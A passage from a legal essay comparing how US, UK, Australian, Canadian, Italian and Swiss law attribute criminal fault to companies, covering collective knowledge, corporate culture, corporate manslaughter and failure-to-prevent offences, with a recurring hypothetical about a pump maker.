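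Nyquist and colleagues describe one important exception: courts have been reluctant to protect a company that deliberately divides up information to avoid liability. In False Claims Act cases, courts have accepted that a plaintiff could in theory prove deliberate indifference by showing that the company's structure prevented it from learning the truth.

In *T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, the court found that a trucking company had wilfully disregarded its duties under safety regulations, because its employees collectively knew that violations were occurring and the company chose not to act. The decision did not go as far as collective intent, although it can appear to. The regulations placed a positive duty on the company, and courts in this line of cases understood wilfulness to include reckless disregard or plain indifference. There was also evidence that the company had disregarded the rules deliberately.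 The case therefore gives a prosecutor little help where the employees were innocent and the offence requires a real intention to break the law.

### The Pacific Gas and Electric prosecution

The most disputed modern case concerns PG&E, the Californian utility that later pleaded guilty over the 2018 wildfire. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes, CBS News reported. Prosecutors did not charge any employee, but they charged the company with knowingly and wilfully violating pipeline safety rules and with obstructing the federal investigation.

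PG&E asked the trial court to dismiss the indictment. The prosecutor had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees without finding that any one of them had acted wilfully. PG&E's lawyer argued that collective knowledge cannot show specific intent, according to Courthouse News.

The court refused to dismiss the indictment in December 2015. It held that a grand jury could consider whether employees who knew of a legal duty and disregarded it had collectively shown that the company's violation was wilful. It stressed that this instruction did not invite jurors to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". The standard of review strongly favoured the prosecution, because a court will dismiss an indictment for an error before the grand jury only if the error prejudiced the defendant.

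In August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of the eleven safety counts. Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, called the case the first in decades in which a court held a company liable on a theory of collective intent. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reported that the government had won without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind.

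Both accounts appear to be wrong about what the jury had to decide. Nyquist and colleagues cite the final instruction on wilfulness, issued in July 2016, which allowed the jury to find that PG&E acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so. Solow writes that jurors could rely on collective knowledge to find that the company acted knowingly, which is compatible with the instruction. But to find that it acted wilfully, they still had to find that one employee had, even if nobody had to name or charge that person.

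The prosecutors did not treat everyone at PG&E as innocent either. The local US Attorney blamed "the choices and priorities set at the top" and praised the workers in the field, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations*. The defence lawyer told the jury that nobody at PG&E was a criminal and accused prosecutors of "second-guessing" (Insurance Journal, 2016).

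One of the convictions suggests a better way to deal with scattered facts. SFBay's *PG&E convicted of safety violations in San Bruno explosion* lists a failure to "gather and integrate existing data" among the five offences. Where the law requires a company to bring its information together, a prosecutor need not treat the company as having known what the combined data would have shown, because the failure to combine them is itself the violation. The prosecution still has to prove whatever mental state the offence requires, but it can look for someone who knew about the duty and ignored it.

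### Adding up carelessness in England

English judges refused to combine employees' lapses into one grave fault of the company's in a different setting, manslaughter by gross negligence. The case, *R v HM Coroner for East Kent* (1987), followed the capsizing of a ferry, and Diamantis notes that the negligence was spread thinly across many employees. The court was reviewing a coroner's ruling, so the ferry company was not on trial.

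The Court of Appeal confirmed this approach in *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, after a manslaughter prosecution over the 1997 Southall rail crash failed. It held that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless the evidence proved that an identified individual was guilty. Parliament replaced this rule in 2007 with an offence based on how the company's activities were managed and organised.

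Adding up carelessness raises a different problem from adding up knowledge. Ten small lapses by ten people are not obviously equivalent to one gross lapse, since each person may have been only slightly less careful than a careful worker would be. But a company that allows ten small lapses to combine may have organised its work very badly. If so, that poor organisation is the serious fault, and a court can examine it directly without adding up the individual lapses.

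### Diamantis's functional test

Diamantis wants to keep the useful part of the collective knowledge doctrine, but he accepts the common criticism that it punishes negligent companies as if they had acted knowingly. Legislatures generally punish knowing offences more severely than negligent ones, so a careless company could receive a penalty meant for a knowing offence.

He also objects to the incentives each existing rule creates. Under respondeat superior, a company is safer if no employee learns too much. Under the strong version of collective knowledge, it has reason to gather and analyse all the information it can, even when the cost far exceeds the harm it could prevent. One court warned that attributing every employee's knowledge to a company, even the newest recruit's, "would likely paralyze a corporation".

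His alternative is to let courts attribute some conclusions but not others. A company would know whatever an employee knows through the job. It would also know anything that follows from its employees' combined knowledge, provided the conclusion is not too distant. Two factors determine the distance:

- **Effort** is what it would have cost this particular company to design and run a system that collected the facts, drew the conclusion and put it in front of an employee. Greater effort makes the conclusion more distant.
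- **Obviousness** depends on how many comparable companies have systems that would have drawn a similar conclusion. The more of them do, the closer the conclusion is.

In the example of the two $5,500 withdrawals, the bank would count as knowing that it had to report them if almost every bank of its size ran cheap software that totalled each customer's daily withdrawals across branches. It would not count as knowing this if the software was expensive and only a few banks had it. Expert witnesses could testify about costs and common practice, while policymakers would set the maximum distance allowed.

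The test is a clear improvement on unlimited inference, because a court would at least have to explain why it attributed one conclusion and not another. It is less clear that the test measures knowledge. A company that lacks a cheap system used by nearly all its competitors has probably been very careless, but that is different from knowing. Diamantis answers that his standard must be stricter than reasonableness. A large majority of comparable companies, not merely most, would have to be able to draw the conclusion with relatively little effort. This makes the test harder to satisfy, but it still compares the company with its peers, which is how the law usually identifies negligence. He could reply that criminal law already counts some states of mind, such as wilful blindness, as knowledge because they are equally blameworthy, but a wilfully blind person at least suspects the truth.

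The effort factor would also reward neglect, because a company that has never invested in compliance would need to spend more to reach the same conclusion. The obviousness factor counteracts this if the company's competitors have done better. But if a whole industry avoids collecting embarrassing information, few firms will have suitable systems and the conclusion will not be obvious for any of them. Diamantis suggests that governments can change industry practice through regulation, which is probably right but does not help with harm that occurs before practices change.

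### The Justice Department's policy since 2025

Federal prosecutors have recently moved away from collective knowledge. In its June 2025 guidelines on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main American law against bribing foreign officials, the Justice Department told prosecutors to focus on individuals' criminal misconduct and not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, contrasted this approach with "collective knowledge theories", as Nyquist and colleagues report.

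Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche stated the position more broadly in December 2025. *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Preview Policy* (Jauregui, Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that he told prosecutors to seek criminal resolutions against companies only when they could identify "one or more culpable individuals" whose conduct could fairly be attributed to the company. He argued that holding individuals accountable deters future misconduct much better than a massive fine paid years later.

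That argument has some force when there is a culprit, but it does not apply when every employee is innocent, because prosecutors then have no individual to hold accountable. The policy amounts to deciding that such cases generally do not belong in criminal court.

Nyquist and colleagues expect little practical change, since courts had already limited the doctrine. This seems right for offences that require an intention to break the law. The effect could be greater for offences that require only knowledge, and in cases where someone was probably guilty but prosecutors cannot work out who. In the PG&E trial, the jury had to find that some employee had acted wilfully, but no employee was charged. Under Blanche's policy, a prosecutor would need to identify that employee and have enough evidence to charge them before seeking to convict the company.

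The policy does not change the law. Galeotti acknowledged that there may be exceptions, and a later administration could reverse the policy in time to prosecute offences committed now.

### The pump example under collective knowledge

In the pump example, it follows easily from the combined knowledge of the engineer and the salesperson that the pump is unsafe in the cold room. The table shows the results for the charge of knowingly issuing a false safety certificate.

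| Version of the case | Adding facts only | Adding facts and drawing conclusions | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty if nearly all similar firms could have made the connection and doing so was cheap |
| (a) No channel for defect reports | Not guilty | Guilty | Same test, but building a channel adds to the cost |
| (b) Managers kept the teams apart | Not guilty, unless a manager committed a crime | Guilty | Same test, whatever the managers' motive |

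The basic case is a harder test of the doctrine than *Bank of New England*. The bank's offence had to be wilful, so the jury had to find something worse than knowledge scattered among employees. The offence of knowingly issuing a false certificate requires only knowledge, and under the strong version of the doctrine that requirement could be met by combining what different employees knew. The company would be guilty of a knowing crime even though everyone involved was honest and took ordinary care, which is the result the court in *Science Applications* wanted to avoid.

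A charge of causing death by recklessness is even harder to prove. Even if a court finds that the company knew of the danger, it must also find that the company consciously chose to run the risk, and nobody at the company made that choice. Combining the employees' carelessness would not establish gross negligence either, because in the basic case none of them was careless.

The strong version of the doctrine also gives the same answer in all three versions of the story. Diamantis's test can distinguish between companies, but its criteria only partly match how blameworthy they are. Two pump makers with the same staff and the same missing channel could receive different verdicts because their competitors had different software. A company whose managers separated the teams to hide defects would face the same questions about cost and common practice as one whose managers never thought about it.

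Solow believes prosecutors can deal with variant (b) without collective knowledge. If an employee deliberately split up information so that the company would not learn the truth, Solow would treat this as wilful blindness and hold the company liable through that employee. Diamantis doubts that wilful blindness covers an executive who keeps information from other people, since the usual rule applies to people who avoid knowledge themselves. In variant (b), the answer may depend on whether the managers also kept the information from themselves. Solow's approach should work if they suspected this particular pump and took care not to find out. Diamantis's doubt is harder to overcome if they had only a general wish to keep bad news from their staff.

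The other instruction given to the Bank of New England jury, on flagrant organisational indifference, fits these differences better. It focuses on what a company did to inform its staff, check their work and respond to warnings, much as some countries' laws on corporate culture do. The pump company in the basic case might have done all of this properly and been unlucky. In variant (a), a jury would want to know why there was no channel for defect reports and whether anyone had asked for one. In variant (b), the separation of the teams would be strong evidence against the company, even if no manager had heard of the cold room.

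## Fault in the organisation itself: culture, policies and systems

In the Bank of New England trial, the judge let jurors consider whether the bank as a whole had been flagrantly indifferent to the law. Statutes in some countries similarly let courts look for organisational fault, meaning fault in a company's own policies, culture, systems or management, regardless of what any one person thought. These laws suit the pump company better than the older rules do, although courts have rarely used some of them.

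### Corporate culture in Australian law

The best-known rule is section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, which covers federal offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A court must attribute the required state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this in several ways, including these four:

1. The board committed the offence with the required state of mind, or authorised or permitted it.
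2. A "high managerial agent" did so, unless the company proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent this.
3. The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question.
4. The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

The section defines culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part of it where the activity takes place. A court can consider whether a senior manager had authorised similar offences, and whether the offender reasonably expected a senior manager to approve. A written ban on bribery will therefore not help a company much if its sales staff have good reason to think their managers want them to pay bribes.

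Lawyers disagree about whether a prosecutor who relies on culture still needs a guilty employee. The section refers to "the commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody must have committed one. *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide for practitioners from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, calls this the "better view". It also reports the law professor Eric Colvin's contrary opinion that the fault can lie in the company's culture "even though it is not present in any individual".

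The Department supports its view with the example of a construction company that neglects safety. A crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a rigger. The company may well be guilty of manslaughter, but the Department asks how a court could tell whether it is guilty of murder. The section does not distinguish a culture that amounts to intention from one that amounts to recklessness, so a culture of neglect cannot show which offence the company committed. The Department concludes that only the driver's own state of mind can settle the question.

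This is a good objection to Colvin's reading, but the Department's solution gives up much of what the culture provisions might have achieved, because it would not help when no employee has a guilty mind. On the Department's reading, any employee, however junior, can supply the guilty mind, and the culture then connects that employee to the company. This would improve on both the directing-mind test and respondeat superior, because it covers junior staff but spares a company with a good culture.

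Courts have had little chance to resolve the disagreement. By 2023, none had decided a case for or against a company on the basis of the culture provisions. One prosecution that relied on them went to trial but ended before the jury could consider it, partly because section 12.3 does not mention dishonesty. The Department had argued in its guide that the section covers dishonesty as a form of knowledge.

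Australia's Attorney-General referred the regime for review, citing its complexity, and the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) offered the government two options. The first would keep the culture provisions but repeal the fourth route, because it is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a culture did not exist. It would also make clear that a prosecutor need not prove that an individual committed the complete offence. The second would require one individual with a guilty mind and give the company a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions. The commission accepted that the second would not deal with fault spread among many people.

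Negligence has a separate and much clearer rule. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that, under section 12.4, a company can be negligent even if none of its employees was, as long as its conduct is negligent "when viewed as a whole". A court can combine the conduct of any number of employees. Evidence of negligence can include inadequate management or supervision, or failing to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who need it. English judges had refused to add up employees' carelessness in this way. The Australian rule avoids some of the difficulty with adding up small lapses because it directs courts to the management and systems behind them.

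### Corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom

The English ruling arose from the capsizing of a ferry that had sailed with its bow doors open. Nearly 200 people died. The company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, according to the case as quoted by Diamantis, but the old law required a guilty individual.

Parliament eventually responded with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation. The way senior management managed or organised the activities must also be a "substantial element" in the breach.

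The 2007 Act defines senior management in almost the same way as the newer senior manager test, but it does not require a senior manager to have committed a crime. The Act's official *Explanatory Notes* (2007) confirm that liability depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities, not on the guilt of individuals.

Jurors may also consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices in the organisation were likely to have encouraged breaches of health and safety law. They only have to decide whether the organisation fell far below a standard, not whether its culture amounted to intention or recklessness, so the Australian problem about the crane driver does not arise.

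The Act has still led to few prosecutions. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 from 2011 to 2023, of which 29 ended in guilty verdicts or pleas. There were eight in 2015 and none in 2018 or 2019. According to the magazine Hazards, campaigners had projected around 45 cases a year. In Scotland, the offence is called corporate homicide. The safety charity RoSPA reports that research by the Scottish Trades Union Congress found no recorded prosecutions there since the Act came into force in 2008.

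The British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant* concludes that the Act has done little more than slightly widen the old identification doctrine, and blames the senior management requirement. Almost all the companies convicted by 2020 were fairly small, and in those companies prosecutors could find a senior manager closely connected to the failure.

Recent cases give this criticism some support. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a law firm's review, describes seven convictions, and in at least four of these cases a court also convicted an individual of a related offence. One case concerned Greenfeeds, where two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed after the company had ignored repeated warnings. The company had to pay £2 million, and a senior manager received thirteen years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter. Prosecutors might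 have been able to convict such a company under the old law.

However, the small number of cases does not prove that the test is at fault. Investigations usually take years, as RoSPA points out, and most companies are small. The convictions also include UK Athletics, a national governing body, which pleaded guilty over the death of a Paralympian in 2017. But few cases under the Act have been of the kind that best justifies it, in which a large organisation failed badly and no individual did.

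On 30 September 2026, police said they had asked prosecutors to consider charges, including corporate manslaughter, over the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London (Reuters, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, 2026). The files cover 20 companies and 54 individuals, and prosecutors expect to decide on charges before 14 June 2027 (Hits Radio, *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*). With so many companies involved, prosecutors may run into a limit of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury look at the management of each organisation as a whole but does not combine the failures of different organisations.

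### Canada's two-step test

Canada changed its Criminal Code in 2004, twelve years after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners. Section 22.1 covers offences of negligence and has two steps. The prosecution must first show that a representative of the organisation committed the offence, or that the combined conduct of two or more representatives would have been an offence if it had all been one person's. Representatives include employees, agents and contractors.

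The prosecution must then show that the senior officer responsible for that part of the organisation's activities departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. If several senior officers shared the responsibility, the court can consider whether they collectively departed markedly from that standard.

The second step limits the first. A company whose employees made several unlucky mistakes is not guilty if its senior officers had taken proper care to prevent them. The court can combine conduct at both levels, so a company cannot easily excuse itself by showing that responsibility was scattered among its managers.

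Section 22.2, which covers offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, is much closer to the traditional rules. The organisation is guilty only if a senior officer commits the offence, directs others to carry out the act while having the required state of mind, or knows about an offence and fails to take all reasonable measures to stop it. Canadian law therefore combines people's conduct to establish negligence, but it still requires a guilty individual for more serious states of mind.

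### Theories of a company's own fault

The British and Canadian statutes are most useful for negligence. Several scholars have tried to explain how an organisation could be more seriously at fault, and each would have a court examine something different.

Pamela Bucy, an American law professor, proposed in 1991 that a company should be liable only if its "ethos" encouraged the crime. By ethos she meant the organisation's own character, distinct from the personal values of its members. A court would look at the company's hierarchy and goals, what it taught employees about the law, how it paid them, and how it had reacted to earlier violations. This test protects a well-run company from liability for one dishonest employee. But a company that is merely careless may not have encouraged the crime, in which case it would also escape liability.

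Under Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite's theory of reactive fault, once a company has caused a prohibited harm, a court asks what the company proposes to do about it. An adequate response might include disciplining staff, changing procedures and compensating victims. A company that fails to respond adequately is at fault, even if nobody can reconstruct who knew what before the harm occurred.

Their approach has practical advantages, because the response is recent and the company is usually in the best position to investigate itself. But it blames the company for something other than the original harm, so a well-run firm could become guilty through a clumsy response, and a reckless one could avoid guilt by hiring good consultants. The theory is more persuasive when harm is repeated, since a company that has seen the damage and changes nothing has accepted it.

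Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, uses this last point in her broader theory of systems intentionality. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) illustrates the theory with a cook. We can tell that someone following a cake recipe means to bake a cake without reading their mind. If the cook claims to be making a classic cake but repeatedly produces pancakes and never corrects the recipe, we naturally conclude that the cook wanted pancakes. Leaving out a step can show a choice as clearly as including one.

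Bant argues that a company intends to run the procedures and practices it adopts and knows their essential features, since they would otherwise work only by luck. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on how the system is built and how the company responds when things go wrong. The company can rebut a claim that it intended the result by showing that a genuine error occurred.

The theory helps explain why a practice can belong to a company and not just to the people who carry it out. Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, reached a settlement in 2017 over bribery that had gone on for years in several countries. In one case, the employee who was the main contact for a corrupt executive at a customer resigned, and the remaining employees continued the practice.

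Two judges of Australia's highest court adopted reasoning like Bant's in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned a college whose courses were funded through a government loan scheme. The college removed safeguards from its enrolment process, although it knew that people might enrol without realising it or be unsuited to the courses. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the court unanimously found this conduct unconscionable.

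Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and Justice Edelman separately developed a similar approach. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, adds that two more of the seven judges supported Gordon's reasoning, but Bant says only that their support is arguable.

The decision is important for the theory, but it was a civil case under consumer law, and the court also held an executive liable for being knowingly involved. It therefore does not show that an Australian court would convict a company of a serious crime when everyone inside it was innocent.

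Edelman's version is also narrower than Bant's, since he referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant objects that harmful practices often develop informally, and that senior staff could escape by saying they had never heard of them. This is a fair objection, but the further a practice is from anything the company's leaders approved or tolerated, the harder it is to say that the company chose it.

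Diamantis would give jurors fewer instructions about where to look. In *Corporate Criminal Minds*, he proposes that they infer a company's state of mind much as they would a person's. Like Thomas, he relies on psychological research into how people judge groups. General Motors admitted in 2015 that it had hidden a deadly fault in its ignition switches, yet prosecutors struggled to prove that any individual had criminal intent. A jury using Diamantis's approach could ask whether concealment best explained what the company did.

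The research suggests that jurors could manage the task, but they may see intention in a company because the harm was terrible or the company is unpopular. Diamantis could answer that jurors are prone to similar mistakes about human defendants. They are, but a human defendant has a real mind that jurors can be right or wrong about. Diamantis deliberately avoids asking whether a company has anything comparable.

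### Management cybernetics

In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Connor Elliott tries to avoid talk of minds altogether. Elliott draws on management cybernetics, a field founded by the British academic Stafford Beer to study how large organisations regulate themselves. Beer divided an organisation into five kinds of system. The two that matter here are operations, which deal with the outside world, and regulation, which receives information about operations and corrects them.

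No regulatory system can take in everything. A thermostat reduces every possible temperature to "too hot" or "too cold" and switches the heater on or off. A company has to simplify too, because its managers could not cope with every detail of its daily work. Elliott proposes that a court ask whether the company simplified too much. If the law requires a company to act on certain information, its regulatory system must be able to gather that information and respond to it.

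Elliott applies his test to the Bank of New England, arguing that its reporting rules were too crude to recognise a customer who split up withdrawals. The trial record suggests a slightly different problem, because the internal memo to head tellers shows that at least one of the bank's written rules was adequate but staff did not follow it. Elliott's test can still cover this, since he would have courts consider how a company usually carries out its policies as well as their wording.

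The test is more concrete than an inquiry into culture, particularly when a regulation specifies what the company has to find out. For general crimes such as fraud, Elliott suggests comparing the company with others in its industry and asking how easily it could have improved its systems, which makes the test look much like one for negligence. He accepts that the test does not show that a company had a mental state as a person does, so it is an awkward basis for convicting a company of a crime that requires knowledge.

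### Whether organisational fault is too vague

The most common objection to these laws and theories is that nobody knows exactly what a culture is or how to prove one. This is a problem because businesses have to know what the law requires, and prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Australia's experience suggests the problem is serious.

Evidence of a company's culture can be more concrete than the term suggests. When the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Australian casino operator Crown, it surveyed staff and interviewed executives about how they experienced the company's culture. An independent expert working for a public inquiry into Crown concentrated on the policies and practices in the parts of the casino responsible for each kind of misconduct. The second method is much better suited to a trial, because a court can examine a bonus scheme or a record of ignored complaints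 more easily than a general mood. Australian courts already consider training, discipline and responses to past breaches when they set civil penalties, although choosing a penalty leaves more room for judgement than deciding guilt.

A bad system may show only negligence, since managers often design procedures badly because they are busy, ill-informed or short of money. Bant can reply that a company may show more than negligence if its system repeatedly causes the same harm and it does not change the system. This reply works well for a college that keeps enrolling unsuitable students, but less well for a single death with no earlier harm to ignore. Bant also expects the company to prove that the harm was a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that the prosecution must prove intention. In many cases it is better to accept that the fault was negligence and convict the company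 of an offence that requires only negligence.

In a large company, one department may be honest while another is corrupt. Section 12.3 allows a court to look only at the part of the company where the offence took place. This makes the evidence more precise, but the conviction still applies to the whole company. One reply is that a person can be honest at work and still be guilty of cheating on taxes. The comparison has some force if head office ignored or rewarded the corruption. If head office had good controls and the department evaded them, the company looks more like an employer whose employees disobeyed it.

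### The pump example and the missing channel

Under the older rules, the missing channel in variant (a) could count only if some individual was guilty, but for a court looking for organisational fault it is the most important fact in the case. The table shows the likely results, assuming the relevant country's law applies.

| Rule and charge | Basic case | (a) No channel for defect reports | (b) Managers kept the teams apart |
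|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 12.3: knowingly false certificate | Not guilty | Not guilty on the Department's view; possibly guilty on Colvin's | Guilty on Colvin's view; otherwise only if an individual was guilty |
| Australia, section 12.4: an offence of negligence | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the failure was serious enough | Probably guilty |
| UK, 2007 Act: corporate manslaughter | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the breach was gross and senior management played a substantial part | Probably guilty, if the managers were senior |
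| Canada, section 22.1: criminal negligence causing death | Not guilty if senior officers took proper care | Guilty if both steps are satisfied | Probably guilty, if both steps are satisfied |

Section 12.4 fits variant (a) almost word for word, because it mentions inadequate systems for passing on information. The 2007 Act also fits well, because the lack of a channel affected the whole company and is naturally regarded as a matter for senior management. If successive managers each assumed that setting one up was someone else's job, a jury can consider the result of all their decisions without finding any one of them grossly negligent.

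The jury would still have to decide how bad the failure was. That would depend heavily on whether other pump makers had such channels, whether safety rules required one and whether anyone had asked for one. A small company that had just launched its first product might have fallen short of good practice without falling far below it, while a large manufacturer that had sold medical devices for twenty years would have much less excuse.

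The Canadian test in section 22.1 combines what several people did or failed to do, but does not expressly combine what they knew. A single person who knew about the fault and the cold room and still signed the certificate would very probably have been criminally negligent. The defence would argue that the signature and the two silences, without the combined knowledge, do not amount to an offence.

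The charge of knowingly issuing a false certificate is harder to prove under every approach. Bucy would find little in variant (a) to suggest that the company encouraged false certificates. Fisse and Braithwaite would wait to see whether the company built a channel after the death. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, tested Bant's theory with a similar puzzle, in which a company's chair makes a false financial statement because two other people each know half of the truth. The reply was that separate pieces of knowledge count only if the people who hold them are part of one coordinated process. The pump company's certification process probably should have connected the engineer and the salesperson to the officer, but in variant (a) it did not.

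Bant could treat the missing channel as part of the system's design, which would be convincing if customers had complained and the company had done nothing. On these facts, a mistake is at least as likely. Jurors following Diamantis would probably also infer carelessness, since it explains the missing channel better than knowledge does. In variant (b), the separation of the teams had a purpose, so both theories would give a court good reason to find something worse than negligence.

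## Offences of failing to prevent harm

For some crimes, British law uses a simpler test than asking a court to judge a company's whole culture or management, which is a large and uncertain inquiry. A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it commits a listed crime, such as paying a bribe, unless the company proves that it had proper procedures to prevent it. The prosecution does not have to prove that the directors knew about the crime.

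### How the offences work

The model is section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, headed *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*. It works in three steps:

1. A person "associated" with the company, meaning someone who performs services for it, bribes another person. An employee, an agent or a subsidiary can all qualify.
2. The briber intends to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company.
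3. The company is guilty unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery.

The first step needs a real offence of bribery, although prosecutors do not have to charge the briber.

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies the same structure to fraud and has been in force since 1 September 2025. It covers only large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The fraudster must intend to benefit the organisation or one of its clients. The defence is slightly wider than the one for bribery, because a company can also avoid liability by proving that it was unreasonable to expect it to have any procedures.

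The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that a salesperson who misleads customers to earn commission also intends to benefit the employer, because the commission depends on the sale. It also explains that even if nobody prosecutes the salesperson, the prosecution must prove the fraud to the ordinary criminal standard at the company's trial. The company can then defend itself by proving on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard, that its procedures were reasonable.

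### Prosecutions up to late 2026

Courts have seen few of these cases. Sweett Group became the first company convicted under section 7 in December 2015, and no company raised the adequate procedures defence until Skansen Interiors did at its trial in March 2018, according to FSP's *Thumbs up for the Bribery Act*. The jury convicted Skansen, a small refurbishment firm that thought a business of its size needed little more than ordinary financial controls and a general commitment to honesty.

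Most large companies settle. In May 2026 a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charges and later drop them if the company pays, reforms and keeps to set terms. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier* reports that Ultra accepted responsibility for failing to prevent bribery over three public contracts in Oman and Algeria, and agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs. Ultra never won the two Algerian contracts and lost money on the Omani one, but it was still liable because the offence depends on what the briber hoped to gain for the company.

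Two trials due in 2027 should produce more case law. The Serious Fraud Office has charged United Insurance Brokers, whose American intermediaries allegedly paid bribes in Ecuador to win reinsurance contracts worth $38 million (*UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*). The trial is due in June 2027 (Coyle, 2025, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*). If the broker contests the charge, a jury will hear a section 7 case brought by that office for the first time. The other defendant, the Stockport accountancy firm Bennett Verby, faces the first charge under a 2017 law against failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. The charge came almost eight years after that law took effect, and the trial is due in September 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion*).

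The fraud offence had produced no publicised case by its first anniversary. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) describes this as unsurprising, because large fraud investigations take years. It also explains why prosecutors may often prefer the senior manager test, under which good procedures are no defence and prosecutors need not prove that anyone meant to benefit the company. Section 199 will probably matter most when the fraudster is a junior employee or an outside agent. A slightly odd result is that a company with excellent controls can escape liability for a dishonest clerk but not for a dishonest head of division who evades the same controls.

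### Italy, Switzerland and the United States

Italy has had a broader law since 2001. Legislative Decree 231 makes a company liable for listed offences that its people commit in its interest or to its advantage. The liability is formally "administrative", although criminal courts impose it. If a senior person committed the offence, the company must prove that it had adopted and effectively used a suitable compliance plan, that an independent body supervised the plan, and that the offender got round it by fraud. If the offender was a subordinate, the prosecution generally has to show that poor supervision made the offence possible. Section 199, by contrast, applies the same test whatever the offender's rank.

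The decree also allows a court to hold a company liable when nobody can identify the offender, though a person must still have committed the offence. This helps with a familiar problem in large firms, where someone clearly falsified a record but investigators cannot tell who.

Article 102(2) of the Swiss Criminal Code covers a short list of serious offences, including bribery, money laundering and the financing of terrorism. A company is liable, whether or not any individual is, if it failed to take all the reasonable organisational measures needed to prevent the offence. The maximum fine is five million francs. Unlike in Britain, the prosecution has to prove that the measures were inadequate.

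The Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a company cannot be guilty when all its staff are innocent, although the words "whether or not any individual is" could suggest otherwise. The case concerned PostFinance, the financial arm of the Swiss post office, which had paid out a large sum in cash that turned out to be the proceeds of crime. The court upheld PostFinance's acquittal because poor controls were not enough to convict it without proof that an employee had committed money laundering, including the state of mind that offence requires.

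American law requires banks to maintain an adequate programme for detecting laundered money, and a bank that wilfully fails to do so commits a federal crime even if no one launders money through it. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) cites this crime as evidence that Congress is willing to punish a compliance failure in itself.

TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 is the largest example. The Justice Department said that the bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring over roughly six years, while executives held down the compliance budget. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank and its American parent agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. The bank also admitted conspiring to launder money, and some of its employees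 had helped the launderers, so the case involved individual wrongdoing as well as the bank's failure to prevent it. Because that failure is a crime only if it is wilful, a prosecutor at a contested trial would have faced the question of whose will counts as the bank's, which also troubled the court in the Bank of New England case.

### Officers who could have prevented the violation

The Home Office guidance states that section 199 does not make individual managers liable for failing to prevent a fraud. American food and drug law, by contrast, can hold company officers personally liable. *Dotterweich* (1943) upheld a company president's conviction without proof of knowledge, and *Park* (1975) explained what such an officer must have done wrong.

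John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, the US Food and Drug Administration wrote to him. Park asked his staff and learned that a vice-president was dealing with the problem. A few months later, inspectors still found signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park was convicted by a jury on five counts and fined $50 on each.

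The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent a violation is not guilty. The defendant must produce some evidence of powerlessness, but the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

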